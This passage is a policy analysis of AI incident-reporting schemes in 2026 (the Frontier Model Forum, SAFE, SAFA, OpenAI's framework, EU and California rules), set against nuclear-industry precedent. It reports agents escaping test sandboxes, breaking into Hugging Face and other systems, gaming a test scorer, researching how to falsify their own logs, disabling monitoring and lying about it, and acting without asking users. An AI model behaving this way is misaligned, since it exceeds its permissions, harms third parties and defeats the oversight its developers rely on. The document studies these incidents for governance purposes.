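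Julien Soriano, another Nvidia executive, told Axios a week after the draft came out that there had been "very little pushback". The alliance had more than 120 members by then, including Visa, Intel and BlackRock, but not the companies with the most to disclose. SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had not joined. Customers and security firms can report much of what agents do to other people's systems, but they can't see what happens inside a frontier developer's test environment.

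In early September, the Open Secure AI Alliance's home page, *AI security has to be built in the open*, still listed SAFE as a request for comments.

### Are observers enough?

Under the draft, governments could take part in SAFE only as "non-controlling observers". Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former United Nations official, objects to this in CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*. He once reported himself to NASA after flying through a corner of restricted airspace, and trusted the reporting system because NASA was a public body with no power to punish him and no commercial interest in the incident. SAFE has no such body. He worries that its founders will define what counts as an incident during the pilot phase, and that everyone else will then have to accept their definitions. He cites the precedent of the body that manages internet addresses, which was formed under private leadership in 1998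 and did not gain broad international legitimacy until 2016.

Accascina wants public institutions to help write the definitions, but he doesn't want governments to have a veto or to read confidential reports. He wants SAFE to publish its lessons by default, with only narrow and temporary exceptions, and he doesn't want the company involved to be the only judge of whether publication is safe.

The point about publication seems stronger than the one about observers. The NRC does not control INPO either, and its staff can watch INPO's evaluations only if the plant agrees. This works tolerably well because the NRC has its own inspectors and reporting rules. A government that only observed SAFE and had no other way to learn about AI incidents would be in a much weaker position. The remedy is probably a better reporting law rather than a seat on SAFE's board.

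A reader replied to Accascina that pilots report partly because air traffic controllers may have seen what happened anyway, and asked what SAFE could offer an AI company. Accascina answered that it would at least provide a common record. That would be useful to others but gives the company little reason to report.

### SAFA: a standards body with no settled powers

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American organisation, funded mostly by industry, that would test the most powerful AI systems before release. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American stockbrokers. On 15 September OpenAI confirmed it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

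The three companies first wanted federal oversight, which a draft executive order would have provided, but not enough of the Trump administration supported the order. *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), a Chinese financial news report, adds that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia had publicly opposed the idea, and that the White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) first reported on 24 September that the three would go ahead without the government. They hoped to launch SAFA by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

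*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that SAFA would write rules on how companies test models before release, how they report safety incidents and who may act as an outside auditor. It would also work out how companies should carry out the safety promises they have already made. The working group had not decided who could join, whether SAFA would run tests itself, or how it would divide the work with the Commerce Department's existing AI testing centre. The group did not expect SAFA to cover Meta or most developers of open models at first, though it might if their models became capable enough.

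These accounts do not say whether SAFA would receive incident reports. It might define a near miss, set a deadline and design a form, then leave companies to send the form to California, to the Forum or to no one. INPO, by contrast, both writes the rules and runs the database. Common definitions would still be useful. American hospitals report to dozens of patient safety organisations that define harm differently, which has weakened the national database.

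No one has explained what SAFA could do to a company that ignored its standards. FINRA can fine or expel stockbrokers because federal law generally requires firms that deal with the public to belong to it, and because the Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, approves its rules and reviews its penalties. Without a similar law and government oversight, SAFA would lack the basis for FINRA's enforcement power, even if it copied FINRA's structure.

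Critics have made two objections to the plan. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails but disputes who should write them. Others doubt that SAFA would do much. According to 李, someone who had been involved in the Forum's work said that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by founding a new organisation. Both objections could be right, because SAFA might be too weak to discipline its founders but still inconvenience their smaller competitors.

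### OpenAI's promise to the public

The fourth arrangement involves a single company, and the public can read what it produces. OpenAI promised a disclosure policy after confirming that its agents had taken over a dormant German wiki. Reuters had reported that the company's leaders had known for weeks and said nothing, according to The Next Web. The policy came out on 16 September 2026 as OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, together with six reports of misbehaviour. ("Misalignment" here means that a model pursues something other than what its developer or user intended.)

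Any OpenAI employee can flag a suspected case, which the company's safety and alignment teams then review. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, describe three tracks:

| Track | When OpenAI says it will publish |
|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | Within six business days |
| Minor investigation | Within 12 business days |
| Larger investigation, generally for complex cases involving other organisations | Later, with no fixed limit reported |

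OpenAI may publish an initial notice before it finishes investigating, and may delay details for legal or security reasons. An employee who wants to disclose a case and is overruled can appeal to senior leadership.

The best feature of the policy is its low threshold. OpenAI says it will lean towards disclosure even when it isn't sure that an incident matters. In one of the first six reports, models had uploaded data and an image to public file-hosting sites to get citations or search results, without asking the user. Nobody was hurt and the models don't seem to have deceived OpenAI, so California would probably never have heard about it. Other developers can read the report and check whether their own agents do the same.

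One of those uploads took place in October 2025 and became public eleven months later. The policy did not exist for most of that time, but it might not have prevented the delay, because the limit of six business days applies only after somebody notices the behaviour and the reviewers assign it to a track. The slowest track also covers the cases outsiders most need to hear about, in which an agent has affected another organisation.

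OpenAI decides what qualifies, analyses it and reports it, and can change the policy at any time. If OpenAI broke the policy and anyone found out, the main penalty would be embarrassment. SB 53 penalises large developers for breaking the safety frameworks it requires them to publish, so OpenAI could make these promises more credible by adding them to its framework. Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, presented the policy as a stopgap while there is no industry-wide standard, and the company says it wants to develop more objective criteria with other developers and regulators.

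### How the four compare with INPO

| | INPO | Frontier Model Forum | SAFE (draft) | SAFA (plan) | OpenAI's policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Every company licensed to operate or build a commercial reactor | Six companies | Open to many kinds of organisation; three leading labs absent in August 2026 | Undecided; three companies behind it | One company |
| Duty to report | Yes, with deadlines | None known | Yes, within four business days | Would set standards for reporting | Self-imposed |
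| Analysis | Own analysts, among about 375 staff | Helps turn shared material into guidance; staffing not public | Promised; staffing not reported | Undecided | OpenAI's own teams |
| Inspection | Visits about every two years | None described | None described | Might come from certified auditors | None described |
| Sanction | Pressure from other chief executives, loss of insurance, suspension | None published | None reported | Undecided | None beyond reputation |

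INPO also lacked some of this at first, and the industry took it fully seriously only after most of a decade and an NRC shutdown order. An AI body that looks weak in its first year could still become useful.

A more immediate problem is that reports would be scattered across several schemes. INPO could trace a rise in emergency shutdowns to four plant systems because every operator's failures were in the same database. If these AI schemes all went ahead, a jailbreak might be reported to the Forum, a break-in at a bank to SAFE, and an agent's odd behaviour in training to OpenAI's website. An analyst who suspected that one flaw had caused all three would have to combine three sets of records that use different definitions, two of them confidential. The Forum says it wants its exchange to work smoothly with other reporting schemes, which would make this easier.

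All four schemes currently depend on companies' own accounts of their incidents, and none sends outsiders into a company to look for incidents that it missed or hid. Auditors certified by SAFA might eventually do this, but auditors who check a company's testing procedures won't necessarily read its logs.

### What antitrust law allows

AI companies compete much harder than nuclear utilities did in 1979, so antitrust law restricts their cooperation more. The main American statute, the Sherman Act of 1890, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and European competition law has similar rules. Competitors can discuss safety under both, but they risk breaking the law if the discussion helps them coordinate on prices, products or release dates.

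Technical warnings carry the least antitrust risk. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which enforce American antitrust law, said jointly that properly designed sharing of cyber-threat information was unlikely to cause antitrust problems. Sharing a jailbreak prompt is similar, since it reveals almost nothing to competitors about prices or plans. In 2015 Congress exempted the sharing of cyber-threat information from antitrust law, but the exemption fits poorly when a model has misled its own developer and there is no attacker. Congress also let the 2015 law lapse for several weeks in late 2025 before reviving it temporarily.

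The Forum's third category is more delicate. If a company tells five competitors that its unreleased model has become much better at hacking, it warns them about a danger that their own models may soon pose. It also reveals how far ahead it is and perhaps when to expect its next product. Limiting recipients to safety uses helps, but a rival's executives will still know what they were told. The Frontier Model Forum says its legal and technical systems ensure antitrust compliance, but it has not published the rules that do this.

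Agreements about conduct carry more antitrust risk than exchanges of facts. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower AI development, and Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Hassabis supported him, The Straits Times reports. Each company can lawfully slow down by itself. But if they used a safety body to agree on when to release models, a court might see competitors restricting output together. Courts treat such agreements with particular suspicion under antitrust law, and good intentions would not be a reliable defence.

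Standards can also exclude competitors, as Gomez complains. In the classic American case, an executive of the dominant manufacturer of a boiler safety device sat on a committee of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers and helped arrange an official letter suggesting that a newcomer's device was unsafe. His company's salespeople then used the letter to discourage customers from buying the device. In 1982 the Supreme Court held the society itself liable, although it had not set out to harm anyone. SAFA would face the same risk if engineers from three leading labs wrote a test that a smaller competitor's model failed.

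Government supervision reduces this risk. Courts have sometimes shielded self-regulation in the securities industry from antitrust claims because a federal commission oversees it. If SAFA's founders went ahead without the government, they would have less of that protection and would lack legal powers like FINRA's.

The antitrust risk is therefore lowest for the weakest arrangement, a voluntary exchange of technical warnings, and rises as a body becomes more like INPO. Suspension from INPO can threaten a utility's insurance, but neighbouring utilities don't usually gain its customers. If SAFA suspended an AI company and insurers or cloud providers then dropped it, the companies that voted for the suspension could soon be selling to its customers.

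## What was reported, and to whom, after the AI incidents of 2026

In the summer and autumn of 2026 the public learned that agents built by OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google had got into other organisations' computer systems. These incidents were the first serious test of three reporting channels: the Frontier Model Forum's exchange, which dated from March 2025, the EU's reporting duty for the most capable models, from August 2025, and California's law, from January 2026.

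| Event | When it happened | Who found it | Reports to authorities | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models | From 11 July, for about two and a half days | Hugging Face | Hugging Face alerted authorities before 21 July; OpenAI told the EU's AI Office, reportedly also before 21 July | 16 July from Hugging Face; 21 July from OpenAI |
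| OpenAI agents took over a dormant German-language wiki | Spring, for about two months | Outside researchers | The European Commission had a report by 7 September; the filing date is undisclosed | By 4 September |
| OpenAI agents used RubyGems, a public software registry, and allegedly tried to exploit a security flaw | May | Outside security researchers | No formal report to the Commission as of 18 September | 11 September |
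| An OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal | June | Unclear | The Australian government heard in September | By 19 October |
| Anthropic models entered outside organisations' systems in four cases | During tests; dates unclear | Unclear | Anthropic told the Commission about the first cases, reportedly before publishing them | Late July to 9 September |
| A Meta model entered another company's systems | During a test; date unclear | Unclear | Unclear | August |
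| Google models entered three companies' systems | During tests; dates unclear | Unclear | Unclear | September |

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) attributes its four cases to cybersecurity tests that a configuration mistake had left connected to the internet. British government testers reported a further case. CNN reported Meta's confirmation in August, and The Indian Express reported Google's in September. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that Australia's prime minister called the direct effects of the Medicare breach minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". His government did not hear of the breach until about three months after it happened.

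The Hugging Face break-in was the last of OpenAI's four incidents but the first to become public, within a week. The three earlier, milder events stayed out of the news for months, although they might have been useful warnings. For instance, OpenAI's agents had been passing messages to one another on the wiki, and in July the agents in the Hugging Face case used an unauthorised message board to coordinate their attack. The wiki incident and the July attack resemble Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island, but nobody has shown that other developers, or OpenAI itself, would have prevented the attack if they had known about the wiki.

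It is also unclear how much OpenAI knew at the time, which matters because a company can't report what it hasn't noticed, even under a stricter law. The company has acknowledged that it detected irregular activity in May, according to Mission Local, but its leaders reportedly learned of the wiki only in the summer.

All four companies belong to the Frontier Model Forum, which runs an exchange partly to circulate this kind of warning. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI used the exchange to tell the others about the activity in May.

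### Hugging Face's report came first

Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it without knowing who was responsible. On 16 July it publicly described the attack, in which an AI agent had carried out more than 17,000 automated actions. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing only some days after Hugging Face had shut it down. By then Hugging Face had alerted the authorities, according to IAPP, an association for privacy professionals. One of Hugging Face's founders later said the company had suspected a frontier lab because the agent was so sophisticated, DW reported.

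OpenAI announced on 21 July that the agents were its own. They had escaped from a supposedly isolated environment during an internal test of hacking ability. A day earlier OpenAI had disclosed a separate escape, in which an unreleased model posted to the code-sharing site GitHub.

The victim, Hugging Face, reported the attack before the developer did, and its report didn't depend on any AI law. That worked because Hugging Face is a technology company that could recognise an unusual attack. A dentist's office would probably have missed it or blamed an ordinary criminal. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, a trade group for small technology firms, similarly warned that such attacks could soon be ordinary for companies everywhere.

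The victim also knew things that the developer's account could leave out. OpenAI said the incident had not affected customer data, but Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Both statements can be true if OpenAI meant its own customers, but someone who had read only OpenAI's statement could easily have concluded that no company's customers were affected.

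A spokesperson for OpenAI told Bloomberg that the company had contacted law enforcement and other government authorities. Bastians and Herbosch confirm that these included the AI Office. The exact date of that contact is less certain. *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*, an article of uncertain origin, reports that a Commission official said on 31 July that both companies had told the Commission about their incidents before making them public. If that is right, OpenAI probably came close to meeting the five-day deadline it accepted by signing the EU's Code of Practice, and may well have met it.

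### California's finding

On 10 August a California legislative committee held a hearing on the attack. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told the committee that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. A Cal OES spokesperson later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

Most of this finding is straightforward, because the attack killed and injured nobody and no one has suggested that it did anything like $1 billion of damage. The only real question is whether the agents deceived OpenAI in a way the law covers. SB 53's testing exclusion applies only to tests designed to elicit deception. KQED reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running, but that test was designed to measure hacking.

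Sixteen days after the hearing, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported that agents had researched how to falsify the records of their own actions. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts its investigators evaluated, agents had succeeded in some places, but only on a small scale.

Cal OES may still have been right. The agents were trying to fool the test's automated scorer, which is different from hiding from the people who supervise them, and the law would also require a materially increased risk of catastrophe. But the state announced its conclusion before the most relevant evidence was public. The falsified records are a problem for every reporting scheme, because developers reconstruct incidents largely from their models' logs.

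A later case looks closer to what the law describes. OpenAI disclosed in October that agents it used internally had suppressed monitoring alerts and disabled monitoring. One of them then falsely denied it, according to ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). OpenAI said the behaviour could be benign persistence that went too far, but it had no satisfying explanation. The incident happened in ordinary use rather than a test, and it involved a false statement about the company's own safeguards. OpenAI may have reported it to Cal OES, or may have decided that it didn't increase catastrophic risk enough to require a report. Outsiders can't tell which, because California keeps such reports secret.

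### The AI Office asks for more

European officials have made more progress, mainly because they can demand information. The AI Office sent its first formal requests to model providers on 24 August, three weeks after it gained enforcement powers, according to Mätzler. By 7 September it had sent them to more than 30 AI companies worldwide, MLex reported.

In October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, disclosed that the AI Office had requested information about security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) linked the requests to OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face and Anthropic's intrusions into three organisations. The office had found the documents the two companies volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI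 Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), a summary of the Euronews report. It is unclear whether these requests were part of the August batch.

The office asked its questions while lawyers were still arguing about whether OpenAI had been required to report to it. The argument hasn't mattered much so far, since OpenAI reported anyway. But a company that relied on the Act's exemption for testing before release and did not report might never receive a request, because the office would have no particular reason to send one.

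Staffing limits how far the office can check the answers. Fortune (2026) reported at the end of July that the Commission was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies, roughly one for each company that received a request.

### METR's six days at OpenAI

OpenAI also invited two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to investigate. They worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in late July and August, and on 26 August they published METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The report was 91 pages long, and OpenAI released its own 37-page account the same day (Fortune, 2026).

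The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, plus more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. They concluded that roughly 1,200 agents had used the message board and that about 700 had joined the attack.

Hugging Face and OpenAI had both described the incident as an attempt to get the answers to a test, but METR found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's scorer worked, so that they could trick it into passing them on impossible tasks. A company that believed the first explanation might respond by guarding the answers more closely, which would not have removed the agents' reason to attack.

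The agreed limits were considerable:

- *Dates.* OpenAI restricted the inquiry to 26 June to 13 July. Nearly all the transcripts came from 7 July or later, so the irregular activity in May was out of reach.
- *Subjects.* Earlier incidents in training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, the company's investigation and its planned fixes were all out of scope.
- *Publication.* OpenAI could remove any non-public information. METR wrote that, except where its report noted otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing else that was important to its conclusions.
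- *Evidence.* The investigators had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth around $400,000, for its experiments. OpenAI became more open as the work went on. It had planned a two-day visit but invited the team back twice, and it gave them a broader set of transcripts after they complained of gaps. METR regards the investigation as an excellent precedent.

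That seems a fair judgement of the science. The inquiry explained the agents' behaviour better than any other public account. But it couldn't investigate what OpenAI's managers knew in May, or why the testing continued. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an AI policy group, told Mission Local that the researchers did a good job but said little about the company's organisational failures. The President's Commission on Three Mile Island had spent much of its effort on failures of that kind.

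METR acknowledged that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting investigators in future, and that this concern affected judgement calls during drafting and editing, though it stands by its conclusions. Regulators face the same problem when they punish people for reporting, though here the investigator has to worry about it. An investigator with a legal right of entry could worry less about losing access.

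METR has since called for independent investigations of the root causes of serious agent misbehaviour. According to The Decoder, it wants investigators to establish which models were involved, under what conditions, and which safeguards were active.

### The wiki and RubyGems

Outsiders found both incidents. Researchers discovered that OpenAI's agents had occupied the German wiki for about two months, and Reuters reported on 4 September that OpenAI's leaders had known for weeks. OpenAI confirmed the incident the next day, and a spokesperson denied that the company's lawyers had discouraged an investigation.

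OpenAI said it treated Hugging Face as a security incident, following its usual procedures for one, and the wiki as an example of misalignment similar to others it had already shared, according to The Next Web. The distinction is reasonable, because Hugging Face had suffered a break-in and nobody had shown any measurable harm from the wiki. But it also meant that whether OpenAI told the wiki's owners, or officials who might have wanted to know, depended on how its staff classified the event.

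Press accounts conflict on whether OpenAI reported the wiki to the EU. On 7 September, Reuters' *OpenAI has sent EU incident report on hijacked German website, Commission says* quoted Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier as saying that such reports were "not just a tick-box". AFP's *EU probing OpenAI agents' takeover of German site* (2026) quoted him as saying, "We have indeed received an incident report." But on 18 September, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* stated that OpenAI had not reported the wiki.

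Regnier's statements to two news agencies are better evidence than Euractiv's account, so OpenAI probably did file a report. Euractiv may have meant that the company had not filed before the story broke, but that is a guess. Regnier would not say when the report arrived. If OpenAI's leaders had known about the wiki for three weeks or more and the company filed only after Reuters published, it would have missed even the Code's longest deadline of 15 days, assuming the wiki fell into one of the Code's categories.

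On 11 September, independent security researchers published evidence that OpenAI's agents had targeted the RubyGems registry in May and tried to exploit a recently discovered weakness. A week later, a Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but had received no formal report.

OpenAI said that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm they had tried to exploit anything. If so, it had no serious incident to report. Even if the researchers are right, a failed attempt might count only as a near miss, for which the EU sets no reporting deadline. Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be reading "serious incident" narrowly. That would explain its silence on RubyGems, but it doesn't fit well with its report on a wiki where nobody had shown any harm. Press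 attention may better explain the wiki report.

The Commission learned about RubyGems because outsiders had examined a public registry. They could not have examined an agent's behaviour inside a company's private network.

### The dismissals

On 9 October OpenAI said it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

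The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

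Both accounts could be partly true. A company can want its staff to help an outside evaluator and still have legitimate rules about which documents they send and how. It can also enforce those rules more strictly against people whose disclosures embarrass it. Deciding between these possibilities would require the messages, the policies that applied to them, and probably a comparison with how OpenAI had treated other employees who broke the same rules.

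The dispute may discourage reporting no matter who is right. METR's investigators needed OpenAI's employees to answer questions and find data. An employee who has watched three colleagues lose their jobs in a dispute over contact with METR may now ask a lawyer before answering, or say less. SB 53's whistleblower protections are less clear than the promise NASA makes to pilots who write to it, and they would probably not reassure that employee much, because they don't list outside evaluators among the people who may receive a disclosure.

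### California's lawsuit and the missing total

State attorneys general also pressed OpenAI for information. Fifteen states demanded that it preserve evidence about the Hugging Face incident. Alabama opened an investigation, according to *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (2026), an AI-written entry in the OECD's incident monitor.

These officials were working partly from public accounts, which led to a mistake about the model. The Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes the model involved as one that OpenAI had "released", but OpenAI says the model chiefly responsible was an internal one that it never released. The mistake is easy to make, but under European law, whether a model was released could decide whether its developer has to report.

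California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced his own investigation in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena on 30 September. He sued on 16 November, alleging that OpenAI endangered the public by developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards, and that its promises about safety were deceptive. The suit is based on the state's law against unfair business practices and on public nuisance, a doctrine that covers interference with rights shared by the whole community.

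Neither Xinhua's report nor the Associated Press story *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) mentions a claim that OpenAI failed to file a required incident report. Such a claim might have been possible in principle, because the unfair-practices law covers "unlawful" conduct, but it would have been awkward after another arm of the state had said that the main incident was below the threshold. SB 53 allows a penalty of up to $1 million for a failure to report, while Bonta is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each proven violation of the older law. He also wants the court to order changes in OpenAI's practices and make the company give up any profits from the alleged violations, which could cost it far more.

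OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the suit appears to single out his company for a problem that every major lab has identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports the company had published, its stronger safeguards and its new framework for identifying misaligned behaviour. OpenAI has disclosed more than most of its competitors. A company that is sued after doing so may regret its openness, and other developers will have noticed the suit.

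Xinhua reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to investigators that agents had escaped its control in tests more than 80 times. It had told the public about only 27 cases. If both figures are right and count the same kind of event, the public had heard about at most a third of the escapes (27 of at least 81). OpenAI might reasonably object that some of the others were trivial or still under review, since its disclosure framework was only two months old.

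The figure of 80 includes only incidents that OpenAI noticed and acknowledged. METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, drew on non-public information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The Decoder reports that it documented 44 incidents across the four companies in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. OpenAI alone later acknowledged nearly twice that number. The gap shows how much a count depends on who asks and on whether the company may decline to answer. It doesn't show that anyone hid incidents from METR, because the two totals use different definitions and cover different periods.

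Nobody has checked the totals of reported incidents against an AI developer's logs, the way federal inspectors checked hospitals' reports against patients' records. The number of unreported incidents is therefore unknown, as is the share of incidents that any of these channels captures. A rise in disclosures could mean that agents are misbehaving more or that companies have started looking for misbehavior.

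In July, KQED warned against drawing conclusions from the silence of other developers, naming Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral, xAI and the Chinese companies. Meta confirmed an intrusion in August, and Google confirmed one in September.

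## Ways to divide reports between industry and government

When AI agents broke into other organisations' systems in 2026, there was no agreed rule on which reports should go to a regulator, which to other developers and which to both. People have proposed several such rules. They are easiest to compare on particular cases, so suppose that one frontier developer has five bad days in a year:

- *The theft.* A hacker copies the weights of the company's best model. The theft injures nobody, and the copy has not turned up anywhere.
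- *The break-in.* During an internal test, an agent gets out of its test environment and reads files on a supplier's server.
- *The disabled monitor.* An agent that writes code inside the company switches off a program that watches it. An engineer notices an hour later and switches the program back on.
- *The shared flaw.* A researcher at the company finds a style of prompt that defeats its model's safeguards, and those of three competitors' models.
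- *The death.* A customer asks a pharmacy's chatbot, which runs on the company's model, about a medicine. The customer takes the dose it recommends and dies.

California's SB 53 might not require a report on any of these. The theft and the break-in injured nobody, a flaw is not an incident, and the death did not result from stolen weights or a loss of control. The disabled monitor might require one, but only if the agent had also deceived the company.

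### Grave events to government, the rest to industry

The most familiar proposal sorts events by severity. The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, supports a version of this. Its director of US AI governance, Caroline Jeanmarie, suggested in Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025) that reporting be mandatory for deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure, and threats involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials, and voluntary for near misses and operational failures. The Institute of Medicine wanted a similar split for hospitals. The Frontier Model Forum also wants reporting laws limited to concrete thresholds or categories of harm.

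Even people who dislike reporting mandates may accept a short list like this. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Bloomberg Government that sweeping requirements would burden developers and could produce information of little use. But he favoured a narrower focus on critical incidents.

A severity rule would send the death to government and the shared flaw to industry, which seems right. The theft is harder to classify because it may be the most dangerous of the five events, yet it has harmed nobody on the day the company discovers it and isn't on the Future Society's list. The NRC's analysts handle such cases by estimating how close an event came to damaging a reactor core, but nobody has a comparable model of what a thief might do with stolen weights.

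Legislators can avoid the calculation by listing theft as serious in itself. Arnold and Llerena recommend this for both model theft and loss of control, and the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would do it. The bill closely copies California's four kinds of incident, but it would count a theft of weights or a loss of control even if nobody was hurt. Developers would have 72 hours to report to the Commerce Department. The pharmacy customer's death would still fall outside the bill unless it involved a loss of control. On 17 September, Saxena reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) that none of the 11 had reached the House floor.

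More fundamentally, Arnold and Llerena object that a company often can't tell whether an agent was being deceptive, or whether an episode shows increased risk, without the investigation that a report is supposed to start. They would instead ask how much the event is likely to change the government's or the public's understanding of the risks. An unexpected escape would then count even if it did no damage, while the tenth escape of a familiar kind might not. This test fits what a regulator should want to know, but it would work poorly as an instruction to companies, whose lawyers could always argue that nobody was surprised. Arnold and Llerena would therefore give an agency the power to write and revise specific rules.

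### Separate channels for learning and accountability

Wei and Heim suggest that policymakers may need several reporting systems, each with one goal, because a single system can rarely serve both learning and accountability. Regulators usually run the systems that hold companies to account. An agency that can't punish anyone is often better placed to run a learning system, partly because people trust it more. A regulator may also prefer not to collect reports that make its own work look bad.

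The Federation of American Scientists has proposed a voluntary, confidential government reporting hub for learning from incidents, which the standards agency NIST would probably manage. CSET's *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* proposes combining mandatory, voluntary and citizen reports, and adding a board to investigate incidents.

In practice, a purpose rule divides documents more than events. After the break-in, the developer would send a regulator the facts, such as which agent was involved, whose server it entered and what it read. The developer would send a learning body its analysis of why the test environment had a route to the internet. American hospitals already divide their documents roughly this way.

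Facts and analysis are hard to separate. The statement "An engineer ignored two warnings" describes a cause that other companies could learn from and is also evidence of negligence. The company would decide which document to put it in.

A neutral and confidential receiver does not guarantee reports either. The Federal Railroad Administration copied aviation's system and also had NASA run it. According to Wei and Heim, only 23 of the 800 American railroad companies took part, and some withdrew because they thought it was ineffective. Getting reports from AI developers may be no easier, because they compete hard, guard technical details, and have almost no unions, which help to run some of aviation's other reporting programmes.

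*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, suggests that developers pay a deposit before joining a reporting scheme and get it back in instalments as long as they take part in good faith. This would give the scheme some of the leverage over its members that insurance gives INPO. But someone would have to judge good faith, and a developer that never joined would lose nothing.

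Wei and Heim also advise collecting reports from several groups, because each may see only part of what happened. They cite a European Commission poll in which consumers with a faulty product told the retailer or service provider 81 per cent of the time and a government agency only 10 per cent. The dead customer's family would therefore probably complain to the pharmacy. The developer and the regulator might never hear of the death unless the pharmacy also had a duty to tell them, or at least an easy way to.

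### Both recipients, and near misses too

Nuclear operators report a serious event to both INPO and the NRC, and neither report replaces the other. IAPS similarly favours reporting by AI developers to both government and industry. Under this rule, developers would report the theft, the break-in and the death to both, and the shared flaw to an industry exchange. They would report the disabled monitor to both only if "serious" includes near misses.

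Zaheed Kara thinks government should be told about near misses too. Kara's GovAI policy brief, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, came out on 18 September 2026 and makes seven recommendations.

The first two would widen what companies must report. Kara would include near misses, as well as incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. Together, these would cover the break-in and probably the disabled monitor. By contrast, *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) covers only incidents after deployment. That limit is harder to defend now that several models have broken into real systems during tests.

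Three more recommendations concern evidence. Kara wants independent investigations of incidents and near misses that are serious enough, more reliable ways to trace an agent to whoever is responsible for it, and rules on which data developers must preserve. Hugging Face stopped the July attack without knowing whose agents were behind it, so better tracing could have saved days.

An investigative body would probably need its own statute to last. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary from the Canary Institute, describes the Cyber Safety Review Board, which the US government set up in 2022 to investigate major hacks. The board's 2024 inquiry into an intrusion at Microsoft identified root causes and led to changes. But the board could not subpoena evidence and had no statute establishing it, and the government dissolved it by departmental memo in January 2025 while it was investigating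 another hack. The commentary adds that the FRONTIER Act would compel incident reports without giving officials any power to investigate them.

Kara's remaining recommendations are to pilot safe harbours and to require developers to plan repairs. Officials would then check that the developers had made the repairs and that other companies had received the lessons. This would address the lack of "closure" that the President's Commission found after Three Mile Island. SB 53 has no similar provision.

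The recommendations on evidence seem the most valuable. If legislators only lowered the reporting threshold, officials would get more company accounts but no better way to check them. The term "near miss" also needs a careful definition, because AI agents routinely run into safeguards.

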